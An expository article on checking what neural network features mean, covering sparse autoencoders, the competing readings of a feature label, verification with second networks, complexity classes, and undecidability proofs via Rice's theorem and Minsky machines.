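# Decidability and Complexity of Verifying What Neural Network Features Mean

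## Features, labels and decision problems

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, but a training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Nobody writes down what those numbers are for, so researchers have to infer their roles from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and start again if it fails. The hypothesis is often a label, a short phrase such as "mentions a bridge" that a researcher attaches to a feature, which is one of the network's internal quantities.

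A label of this kind is a general statement about every text the network could receive, including texts nobody has written yet. The theory of computation addresses whether an algorithm can check such a statement exactly and how much computation this takes. The answers depend on assumptions about the network, its arithmetic and its inputs.

### From input to activation

A neural network computes on lists of numbers. In a ReLU network, the input is a list of fixed length, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and its result is the neuron's activation. The next layer does the same to the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. For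 example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, its total on the input (3, 1) is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so its activation is 4. On the input (1, 2), its total is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so its activation is 0.

As long as the same ReLU neurons stay above zero, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Complications arise when neurons switch on or off, because each on/off pattern can give a different weighted sum, and a hundred neurons have up to 2^100 patterns.

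Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Every layer then updates these vectors in two steps. For each token, the attention step computes a score against the tokens before it and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average information from those tokens and adds the result to the current vector. This is how the word "Golden" can affect the vector at the word "Bridge". The feed-forward step passes each vector separately through a small network much like the ReLU network above and adds the result. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A transformer can process texts of different lengths with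 the same learned weights, whereas a ReLU network accepts inputs of only one size.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is a number that a network computes internally from its input, and it fires on an input when that number exceeds a fixed threshold. A transformer computes the number at every token, so a feature fires on a text if it fires on at least one token.

Individual neurons turned out to be poor candidates for labelling. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short label fits it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A layer has only n neurons, but the number of almost perpendicular directions in its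 activation space grows exponentially with n. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, the network can give each concept its own direction with only a little interference between them. On this view, labels should apply to directions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs.

Someone still has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector a and computes a large number m of units, usually many more than a has entries:

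fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild a from these units, giving each one a direction dᵢ and adding a constant vector c:

a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ. The penalty pushes most units to exactly zero on any given input, so only a small number are left to reconstruct the activation vector. Researchers hope that each unit then stands for one recognisable thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

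That leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and it is doubtful that the units are the ones the network itself uses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) refers only to "candidate" feature directions and warns against reading them as the unique correct set. Sharkey and colleagues add that the units depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, and that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. This dispute matters less for checking labels than one might expect, because the value of a neuron, direction or autoencoder unit is a definite number computed from the input by a known calculation, and one can ask exactly when it is large.

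### From the strongest examples to a label

To label a feature, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the feature, and looks for what the top ones share. For images, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) takes a concept that recurs among the top-activating images to be the one associated with the feature. Few people still do this by hand at scale. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while studies that rely on manual inspection usually cover about a hundred. Language models now write most of the labels and also grade them, and there are no known correct labels to check either step against.

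Suppose someone checks a language model feature labeled "mentions a bridge" by reading the twenty passages in a dataset that activate it most, and finds that all of them mention a bridge. What does this establish?

The twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly show less about its meaning than they seem to, because they leave out all the weaker activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, describes a feature it labels "transit infrastructure". One of the feature's strongest passages describes train lines that all have to cross one particular bridge, and another describes traffic on the approaches to bridges and tunnels. Anyone who saw only those two could reasonably label the feature "mentions a bridge". The others concern an undersea tunnel, an aqueduct and the rail tube under San Francisco Bay. The feature also activates strongly on trains, ferries and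 even wormholes, and weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for a part.

The best-known feature in the same study is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations from 0 (the text is irrelevant to the label) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, and scores fell as activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the grader found the median text that activates the feature irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge.

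It is reasonable to raise the threshold and count only strong activations as firing, since the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour and Templeton and colleagues expected very weak ones to mean little. This helps with texts that activate the feature without mentioning the bridge, but it can only increase the number of texts that mention the bridge and leave the feature below the threshold. The researchers reported more difficulty in measuring this second kind of error, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they fed in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time.

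The other gap lies outside the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the sorting for single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, on different collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top ones described historical events and opened with a date. In a sample from online novels, they described people pulling objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

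Their control condition counts more heavily against the method. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons and for 82% of directions chosen at random. They both found one in only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. So the top examples often do share a theme, but this is weak evidence that the direction has a single meaning. The study tested neurons and random directions in a small model, and the evidence may be stronger for a unit in a well-trained autoencoder. Even then, the examples would leave almost all possible inputs unchecked, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, and no dataset covers a noticeable fraction of them.

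Experiments on a feature's effects also don't establish that a label for its inputs is correct. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence about how the feature affects the output, but the label "mentions a bridge" describes the inputs that activate it.

### Decision problems and reductions

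Before asking whether an algorithm can verify a feature's label, we have to state the task as a decision problem. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases, called instances, each of which can be written as a string of symbols. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and 91 is an instance whose answer is no. For labels, an instance consists of a network's weights, a feature, a threshold and the label, stated exactly, and the question is whether the label holds on every allowed input.

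A problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Undecidability always applies to a whole set of instances, because any single instance has a fixed answer that a trivial program can print. For one fixed network and one fixed label, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

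Most proofs that a problem is hard use a reduction, an algorithm that converts every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A, so if A is known to be hard, B is hard too. To show that checking labels is hard, one takes a problem already considered hard and encodes its instances as networks with labels. The reverse conversion, from label-checking to a hard problem, would not show that label-checking is hard, because easy problems can also be converted into hard ones.

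### The complexity classes

Decidable problems differ enormously in the resources needed to solve them. *Complexity Theory* (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012) describes how the field measures resources such as time and memory, and how most common problems fall into a small number of classes. These measurements track how resource use grows with the size of the instance, n. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, usually counts as feasible, but exponential growth like 2ⁿ is already infeasible at n = 100.

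Most of what follows uses the example of a delivery firm that has a list of towns, the distances between them and a limit in kilometres. The firm wants to know whether there is a round trip that visits every town once and stays within the limit. This is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, whose original version goes back to the 19th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

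- P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The delivery problem belongs here: a dispatcher who has found a good route can show it, and anyone can add up the distances.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. "Does every round trip exceed the limit?" is in coNP, since one short route refutes it. A universal label has the same shape whenever one short, easily checked input is enough to refute it.
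- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME is NP on a larger scale: the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time.
- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory.
- #P (read "sharp P") contains counting problems instead of yes-or-no questions. Its version of the delivery problem is how many routes stay within the limit.

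The classes are known to satisfy P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE, where ⊆ means "is contained in", and coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. Counting is at least as hard as NP and coNP, because knowing whether the count is zero answers both kinds of question, and it can be done in polynomial memory. Whether NP is strictly larger than P is an open problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard P ≠ NP as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. P is provably smaller than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE.

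A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The delivery problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers call a decidable problem intractable if it has no polynomial-time algorithm. NEXPTIME-complete problems are proven to be intractable, but the intractability of NP-complete problems rests on the assumption that P and NP differ.

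### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that receives a claim, here a network with a label, and either approves it or does not. It is sound if it never approves a false claim, and complete if it approves every true one. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to NP-completeness.) Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

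Suppose the label on the bridge feature means that every text on which the feature fires mentions a bridge. One verifier reads the top twenty passages and accepts the label if they all mention a bridge. If all twenty are above the threshold and the reader makes no mistakes, this verifier is complete, because it accepts the label whenever the label is true. It is not sound, because the feature may also fire on a twenty-first passage that does not mention a bridge. A verifier that is sound and complete and always halts would decide the problem. If the problem is undecidable, any verifier that always halts will therefore accept some false labels or reject some true ones.

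## What a feature label claims

A verifier needs a precise claim to check, and the label "mentions a bridge" could stand for several. Write F(x) = 1 if the feature fires on text x and F(x) = 0 if it does not. Write c(x) = 1 if x mentions a bridge and c(x) = 0 if it does not, and let X be the set of texts that the claim covers. The label then has at least five readings:

- (a) The feature fires only if a bridge is present: for every x in X, if F(x) = 1 then c(x) = 1.
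- (b) The feature fires whenever a bridge is present: for every x in X, if c(x) = 1 then F(x) = 1.
- (c) Both hold, so F(x) = c(x) for every x in X.
- (d) The two usually agree: for a random x from a stated distribution D, F(x) = c(x) with probability at least 1 − ε.
- (e) The feature has the effect its label predicts: changing its value changes the model's output accordingly.

### Hard cases for the bridge feature

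Suppose the feature fires on "The dentist fitted a bridge to replace a molar," where the bridge is a false tooth anchored to the teeth beside it. If c counts only structures that people or vehicles can cross, this text refutes both (a) and (c). It doesn't affect (b), which concerns only texts that mention such a structure.

The text "Leave the motorway at the sign for the Severn Bridge" names a bridge without describing it. If a bare name counts as a mention and the feature does not fire on this text, then (b) is false. If the label instead means "describes a bridge", the text is not a counterexample.

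A metaphor such as "the scholarship was her bridge to university" can refute (a), as the dentist's sentence does, but it may hardly affect (d). If one text in 10,000 uses the word this way and the feature fires on every such text, the rate of disagreement rises by only 0.0001. This tolerance is a drawback when the concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulated a concept present in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron that fires on 5% of them. The neuron fires on 90% of the inputs with the concept, and the two agree on about 95% of all inputs. But the concept is present in only 1.8% of the cases where the neuron fires, so (a) fails badly. A neuron that never fired would do even better on (d), with 99.9% agreement.

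It therefore helps to measure the two directions separately. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took a label to mean (c) and tested 300 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They chose neurons whose labels, written by GPT-4, had scored well in an earlier automated test. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted the label, which measures (b). Only 50% of the phrases on which they fired fitted the label, which measures (a). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Yan and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which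 swaps the two words.)

Reading (e) is independent of the rest, because a network can compute a number that its later layers don't use. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) distinguishes experiments that change the input and measure the neuron from experiments that change the neuron and measure the output. If replacing "bridge" with "ferry" in a text lowers the activation, that shows what the feature responds to, so it bears on (a) and (b). Testing (e) requires changing the feature itself and measuring the output.

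Huang and colleagues use an interchange intervention to test whether a neuron carries a concept. They run the model on a source text and record the neuron's value, then run it on a base text with the neuron held at that value. If the neuron carries the concept, the model should give the source text's output. For a neuron labelled "years", the base could be "The year after 2023 is" and the source "The year after 2000 is", and the intervention should change the output from 2024 to 2001. The claim is that the intervention works for every pair of texts in the task.

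The dental bridge example can also test the causal claim. Suppose a model continues "The dentist's new bridge connects two" with "teeth" and "The city's new bridge connects two" with "towns". If the feature represents a bridge one can cross, copying its value from the city text into the dentist text should change "teeth" to "towns". If the output stays the same, the causal claim fails on this pair, even if the feature fires on exactly the right texts.

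Huang and colleagues found that changing neurons chosen by GPT-4 label had about as much effect on most tasks as changing neurons chosen at random. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as its label predicted. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that even a large effect would not have shown that the labels were accurate.

### The specification problem

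All five readings need the concept function c. It appears in the formulas for (a) to (d), and predicting how the output should change in (e) requires knowing which texts involve a bridge, and in what sense. The hard cases depended on choices about c that were unrelated to the network, so two people could agree on the feature's activation for every possible text and still disagree about whether its label is true.

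Yan and colleagues note that a text description such as "cat" is not a formal definition, and they define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a probability between 0 and 1. This specifies what kind of object a concept is, but not which function corresponds to "bridge". Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings, and they find problems even with "years between 2000 and 2003". English leaves it open whether 2000 and 2003 count, and the set is infinite because it also includes strings such as "the year before 2002". Other labels are even less precise. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks, and more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain "related to".

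The same difficulty arises when engineers want to prove that a driving network is safe. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) considers the requirement that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Stating it formally would require describing every possible stop sign, at every angle and position, in pixels. Anyone who could do that could program a stop-sign detector directly, without machine learning. Researchers call this the specification problem and get around it by replacing c with something a computer can evaluate.

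### Annotated examples and written rules

The simplest replacement is a finite set of inputs that people have already annotated. Network Dissection, an early method for labelling neurons in image networks, uses a dataset called Broden, whose annotations show which pixels belong to which concept. On such a set, c is a lookup table. A program can check (a), (b) and (c) exactly by running the network on every image, but the result covers only those images.

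The choice of examples also matters. To test a label, Huang and colleagues had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence containing each one. To test the other direction, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. This is sensible for getting a clean measurement, but it removes many of the cases on which the label's meaning depends.

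A written rule covers all inputs. Huang and colleagues used small pattern-matching programs for labels about spelling, where the rule is the concept. The rule "contains the letters b-r-i-d-g-e" is also fully defined, but it isn't what anyone means by "mentions a bridge". It accepts the dentist's sentence and the word "Cambridge", and it rejects "the Golden Gate at dawn".

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) introduces a richer language for labels. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, a "field" matches any word from a conceptual domain, and a "context" restricts a match to a subject area. The bridge label could be written as the lexeme "bridge" in the context of transport, or as the symbol "Golden Gate". Both exclude dental bridges. In tests on two small language models, these labels performed about as well as ordinary English ones and were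 shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods.

However, no rule determines which texts are about transport or which words belong to a field. In the tests, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, made those judgements. The notation makes a label's structure exact, but its vaguest words remain as vague as before. Boggust and colleagues do score different readings of a label separately. To test (b), they generate texts from a description and check that the feature activates on them. To test (a), they check whether the description matches texts known to activate the feature. To test (e), they check whether the description matches what the model writes when they force the feature on.

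### A second network as the concept function

When a concept is hard to define with rules, one can train a network to recognise it and use that network in place of c. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for a network developed by Audi, which takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to and the car's orientation there. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left".

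The method starts with images that a person has labelled by whether the road bends right. These are used to train a small classifier, the input property characterizer, which takes as input the driving network's activations at a layer close to the output. It must classify every training image correctly. The next step is to check whether any set of activations at that layer would make the characterizer output "right bend" while the remaining layers produce a forbidden steering command. If none exists, the network never produces a forbidden command for an image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend. The proof only covers the last few layers, which makes it feasible for a large network.

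A proof covering every conceivable set of activations would include values that no real road produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the proof to a region that encloses all the activations seen on the training images, and a monitor warns the driver's system whenever the activations leave that region. Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight. For some other concepts, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the trained characterizer did barely better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the layers near the output had already discarded this information because the steering task did not need it.

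The method assumes "perfect generalization", which means that for all possible images, the characterizer outputs 1 if and only if the road bends right. The characterizer's output is a number computed from the network's activations, so it is itself a feature, and "the road bends right" is its label. The assumption is reading (c) of that label, so the proof about steering assumes the kind of claim that is so hard to check.

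Xie and colleagues use a separate second network, the specification network g, which reads the image directly. The stop-sign requirement becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate", where f is the driving network. This is a statement about the numbers in two networks, and existing solvers can try to prove it. Reading (a) of the bridge label has the same form: if F(x) = 1, then g(x) = yes. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

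They tried the approach on small networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons. The claim was that if g classifies an image as belonging to a given class, the network does too. The verifier proved this for every traffic-sign network. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every run except one, which reached the time limit. A counterexample shows that f and g disagree, but not which is wrong. A proof also needs careful interpretation, because the claim is trivially true if g never outputs yes.

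The set X is also hard to specify. When Xie and colleagues checked a related claim over all possible images, the counterexamples were often random noise. They got more recognisable ones by adding an autoencoder trained to reproduce realistic images and counting only the inputs it could reproduce well. But the definition of "realistic" then depends on a trained network too.

### When the second network is wrong

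Suppose a test drive produces 10,000 images, and the road bends strongly right in 1,000 of them. The characterizer outputs 1 on 980 of these and misses 20. It also outputs 1 on 50 images without a right bend. A solver then proves that the driving network never steers far left when the characterizer outputs 1.

The proof covers 1,030 images but not the 20 missed bends. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image has the property but the characterizer misses it, here 20/10,000 = 0.002, and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, or 99.8%. This figure makes the proof's coverage of right bends look better than it is, because most images show no right bend. Among those that do, the proof leaves out 2%. The network might steer correctly on those as well, but its errors may coincide with the characterizer's, because the characterizer takes the network's own activations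 as input. If glare prevents the early layers from registering the bend, the characterizer misses it and the car may steer left on the same image.

If the road bends left in some of the 50 false-alarm images, the solver reports a violation even though the network is right to steer left. In this example, the misses make the method unsound, and the false alarms also make it incomplete.

For reading (a) of the bridge label it is the other way round. Suppose g outputs yes on the sentence about the dentist, because "bridge" nearly always meant a structure in its training data. If the feature also fires there, a solver can correctly prove that g outputs yes whenever the feature fires, and the label is still false. The proof does establish a bound. Every text on which the feature fires without a bridge must be one of g's false alarms, so

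P(F = 1 and c = 0) ≤ P(g = yes and c = 0).

Similarly, a proof that the feature fires whenever g outputs yes limits violations of (b) to texts where g misses a bridge. Both error rates of g still depend on c, so nobody can prove them small without the missing definition. People have to estimate them by judging a sample of texts.

### Claims about a whole interpretation

Researchers often want to explain an entire computation, in which one labelled quantity feeds into the next. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for what such an explanation claims. They split the network into n components and write the interpretation as a readable program with n matching steps h₁, …, hₙ. An abstraction function αᵢ translates the network's activations after component i into the program's symbols, and a concretization function γᵢ translates symbols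 back into activations. (This γᵢ is unrelated to the error probability γ above.)

For an input x, let aᵢ be the network's activations after component i, and let sᵢ be the program's state after i steps. Each axiom has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a distribution D, at every i:

1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ. The program, run from the beginning, predicts the network's internal state.
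2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)). Step i makes the right prediction when it starts from the network's actual previous state.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the rest of the network continues from γᵢ(sᵢ), the final output stays the same.
4. Component replaceability: the final output stays the same if only component i is replaced by step i of the program.

For a single feature, αᵢ could indicate whether the feature fires and sᵢ could be c(x). Prefix equivalence then becomes reading (d). The two replaceability axioms are causal claims similar to reading (e). They also require a concept function, because the program has to compute the concept. Palumbo and colleagues have such a function because they study tasks with formal definitions.

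Their main example is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT. It takes ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁" and decides whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all of them. According to their interpretation, the first block of the network reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test possible assignments, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons activates strongly enough. They estimate ε from test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For reading the clauses, their description of this step matched the network on every test formula, which gives ε ≈ 0.00004. For the 34 neurons, the best description had ε ≈ 0.18, so it often got at least one of them wrong. A simpler description predicted the neurons less accurately, with ε ≈ 0.31, but substituting it into the network changed the final answer less often (0.3% against 1.3%),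 so an analyst who looked only at outputs would have preferred it.

A small ε for each component does not guarantee a small ε for the whole. If every step has an error rate of at most ε₀, the error after i steps can be as high as iε₀. With 100 components and ε₀ = 0.01, that bound is 1, which is useless. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the effect by replacing 1% of the clauses produced by the first step of their program with random ones. The component equivalence scores of the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own activations, but the error of the full program rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

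The value of ε also depends on what counts as equal. Palumbo and colleagues treat "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is logically correct, but if the order has to match, ε for the first component rises from 0.00004 to 0.85. They also tested a published interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 and has continuous internal values. The match at the middle step was perfect on the test data when they counted two intermediate states as equal if both led to the same later results, but ε was 1 when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead.

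## When no algorithm can check every label

Suppose a research team has defined a concept function exactly, so that everyone agrees which texts mention a bridge. The team still has to find out whether the label holds on every text. For some classes of network, no single program can always return the right answer for every network and feature, even when the label is as simple as "begins with the token t".

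The usual argument that no algorithm can check every label relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The argument works for networks that can run for an unlimited number of steps. Computing a feature's activation on a given text takes a limited number of steps, so features need a separate proof.

### Rice's theorem

A program computes a partial function, meaning that it returns an output on some inputs and may run forever on others. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and write φₑ for the partial function that program e computes. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states the theorem as follows: if S is a set of computable partial functions that contains at least one of them but not all, then no algorithm decides, for every e, whether φₑ belongs to S.

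For example, S could contain the functions that return 1 on the input "bridge". Some programs compute such a function and others don't, so no algorithm can correctly decide which do for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines", because a short program and a long one can compute the same function. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies the theorem to traits such as moral behaviour, describes this as the difference between semantic and syntactic properties.

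The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could decide membership in S. Let A be a program whose function is in S, and let B be a program whose function is not. The second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code, so we can write a program P that runs the algorithm on P's own code. If the algorithm answers "in S", P then does what B does. If it answers "not in S", P does what A does. Either way, the algorithm is wrong about P.

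### From programs to networks

To apply this to labels, fix the concept function c and the set of texts X, and let S be the set of all functions F for which the label holds, say under reading (a). The argument then needs three premises:

- The class of networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape. There must also be an algorithm that converts each machine into a network.
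- Whether the label is true depends only on the function the network computes.
- The label is true of some networks in the class and false of others.

If all three hold, no algorithm can check the label for every network in the class. The theorem puts no condition on c, so a better definition of "bridge" would not help.

Almost every label meets the requirement of being true of some networks and false of others. Under reading (a), for example, "mentions a bridge" is true of a feature that never fires and false of one that fires on every text. The exceptions are labels such as "is a text", which is true of every feature under (a).

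Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and so can run for any number of steps, can simulate Turing machines. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves Rice's theorem directly for such networks. For transformers, the survey in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) names a 2021 paper by Pérez and co-authors as the fundamental work. They used an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one part reads the input and another generates output one step at a time. Each generated step reproduces one step of the Turing machine, including its state, the symbol it writes and the movement of its head.

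Pérez and co-authors assumed hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Real transformers use softmax attention, in which every token gets some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers are also Turing-complete, provided they write out intermediate steps and receive information about the relative positions of tokens.

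This premise is stronger in some papers than in others. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can reverse engineer every computational system. Its proof allows each node to apply any computable function to an infinite set of values, which is far more than a ReLU neuron can do.

The remaining premise is that the label depends only on the function computed. Readings (a) to (d) meet this premise even though the feature is inside the network, because we can remove all the later layers and have the network output 1 if the feature's activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. This shortened network computes F, and those readings depend on nothing else about the original network. Reading (e) does not meet the premise, because it can be true of one network and false of another with the same feature values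 and outputs.

### Properties of how a program computes

In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) extended Rice's theorem to some properties of this kind. They assign each program a function that describes some aspect of its computation, such as its running time on each input, then group programs whose functions count as equivalent. For running time, a group might contain all programs whose time grows in proportion to the square of the input's length.

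Suppose an algorithm can build one program's result into another as a fixed input while preserving the description, up to equivalence. Suppose also that a universal program can run any other program while preserving its description in the same sense. Then no algorithm can decide membership in a set of programs that contains one whole group and no member of another. In particular, no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time on a one-tape Turing machine grows at most in proportion to n log n.

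The theorem also limits algorithms that are allowed to make mistakes. An over-approximation of a set contains all its members and possibly some others, called false positives. Baldan and colleagues proved that every decidable over-approximation of a non-trivial property includes programs from every group and has infinitely many false positives. If there were only finitely many, an algorithm could list them as exceptions and decide the property exactly, which the theorem rules out.

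Suppose a sound verifier always halts and checks whether a program returns zero on at least one input. It must reject every program that always returns one. Because the verifier always halts, the set of programs it rejects is decidable. Any decidable set that contains every program for one computable function also contains at least one program for every other computable function. The verifier therefore rejects some program that always returns zero, even though that program meets the condition being checked.

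The same holds for labels, if the class of networks can simulate every program. For every function that fits the label, a sound verifier that always halts rejects at least one network that computes that function. The verifier may approve another network that computes the same function, so a rejection is weak evidence that the label is false.

Whether causal labels meet the two conditions depends on how one defines a feature's effect. Baldan and colleagues give an example that does not meet them, the number of variables a program accesses on each input. They treat this number as always defined, but the conditions require some program's description to be equivalent to a function defined nowhere. The activations of a network that always halts fail the conditions for the same reason.

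### Why encoders need a separate proof

A transformer encoder reads a whole text and returns one result without generating anything. It always halts because it has a fixed number of layers. A transformer chatbot can generate text indefinitely, but computing the activation of one of its features on a given text also takes a single pass through the layers. The results by Pérez and co-authors and by Jiang and colleagues depend on unlimited generation, so they don't apply to F(x).

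The conclusion of Rice's theorem is false for encoders. For example, the claim "the feature fires on the text *bridge*" depends only on the function F, and is true of some encoders and false of others. It is undecidable for programs in general, but for an encoder we can decide it by running the network once on that text.

Labels that make claims about infinitely many texts remain difficult to check. To prove that no algorithm can check all of them, one needs a reduction that turns each instance of an undecidable problem into an encoder with a label.

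### A feature that fires on halting runs

Checking a record of a computation is much easier than predicting whether the computation will end. A network with a fixed number of layers can't simulate a machine for a million steps, but if the input text contains the whole record of the run, the network only has to check that each step follows from the one before.

A Minsky machine makes this easy to see. It has a finite number of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. In each state it either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and otherwise subtracts 1 from it. Whether such a machine ever reaches its final state is undecidable. Here is a small machine M that uses only one counter, which starts at zero:

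- In state A, add 1 and go to state B.
- In state B, if the counter is above zero, subtract 1 and stay in B. If it is zero, go to the final state.

M adds 1 to the counter, subtracts 1, detects that the counter is zero and halts. Three tokens can record this run: "added, now B", "subtracted, now B", "zero, now final".

Let t be a token that never occurs in such records. Suppose a feature has the label "begins with t" and fires on a text if the text begins with t or is a complete record of a halting run of M. The label is false because the feature fires on the three-token record, which does not begin with t.

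Suppose we change one rule of M so that M returns to state A after subtracting. The counter then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The counter is always 1 when M enters state B, so M never reaches the final state. No text records a halting run, so the feature fires exactly on the texts that begin with t.

Likewise, for every Minsky machine M, the label "begins with t" is exactly right if and only if M never halts. A program that could check this label for all features built in this way would solve the halting problem for Minsky machines, which is impossible. Checking the label is therefore undecidable under readings (a) and (c). Reading (b) is always true here, because the feature fires on every text that begins with t. Reading (b) becomes undecidable too if the feature instead fires on a text beginning with t unless the rest of the text records a halting run of M.

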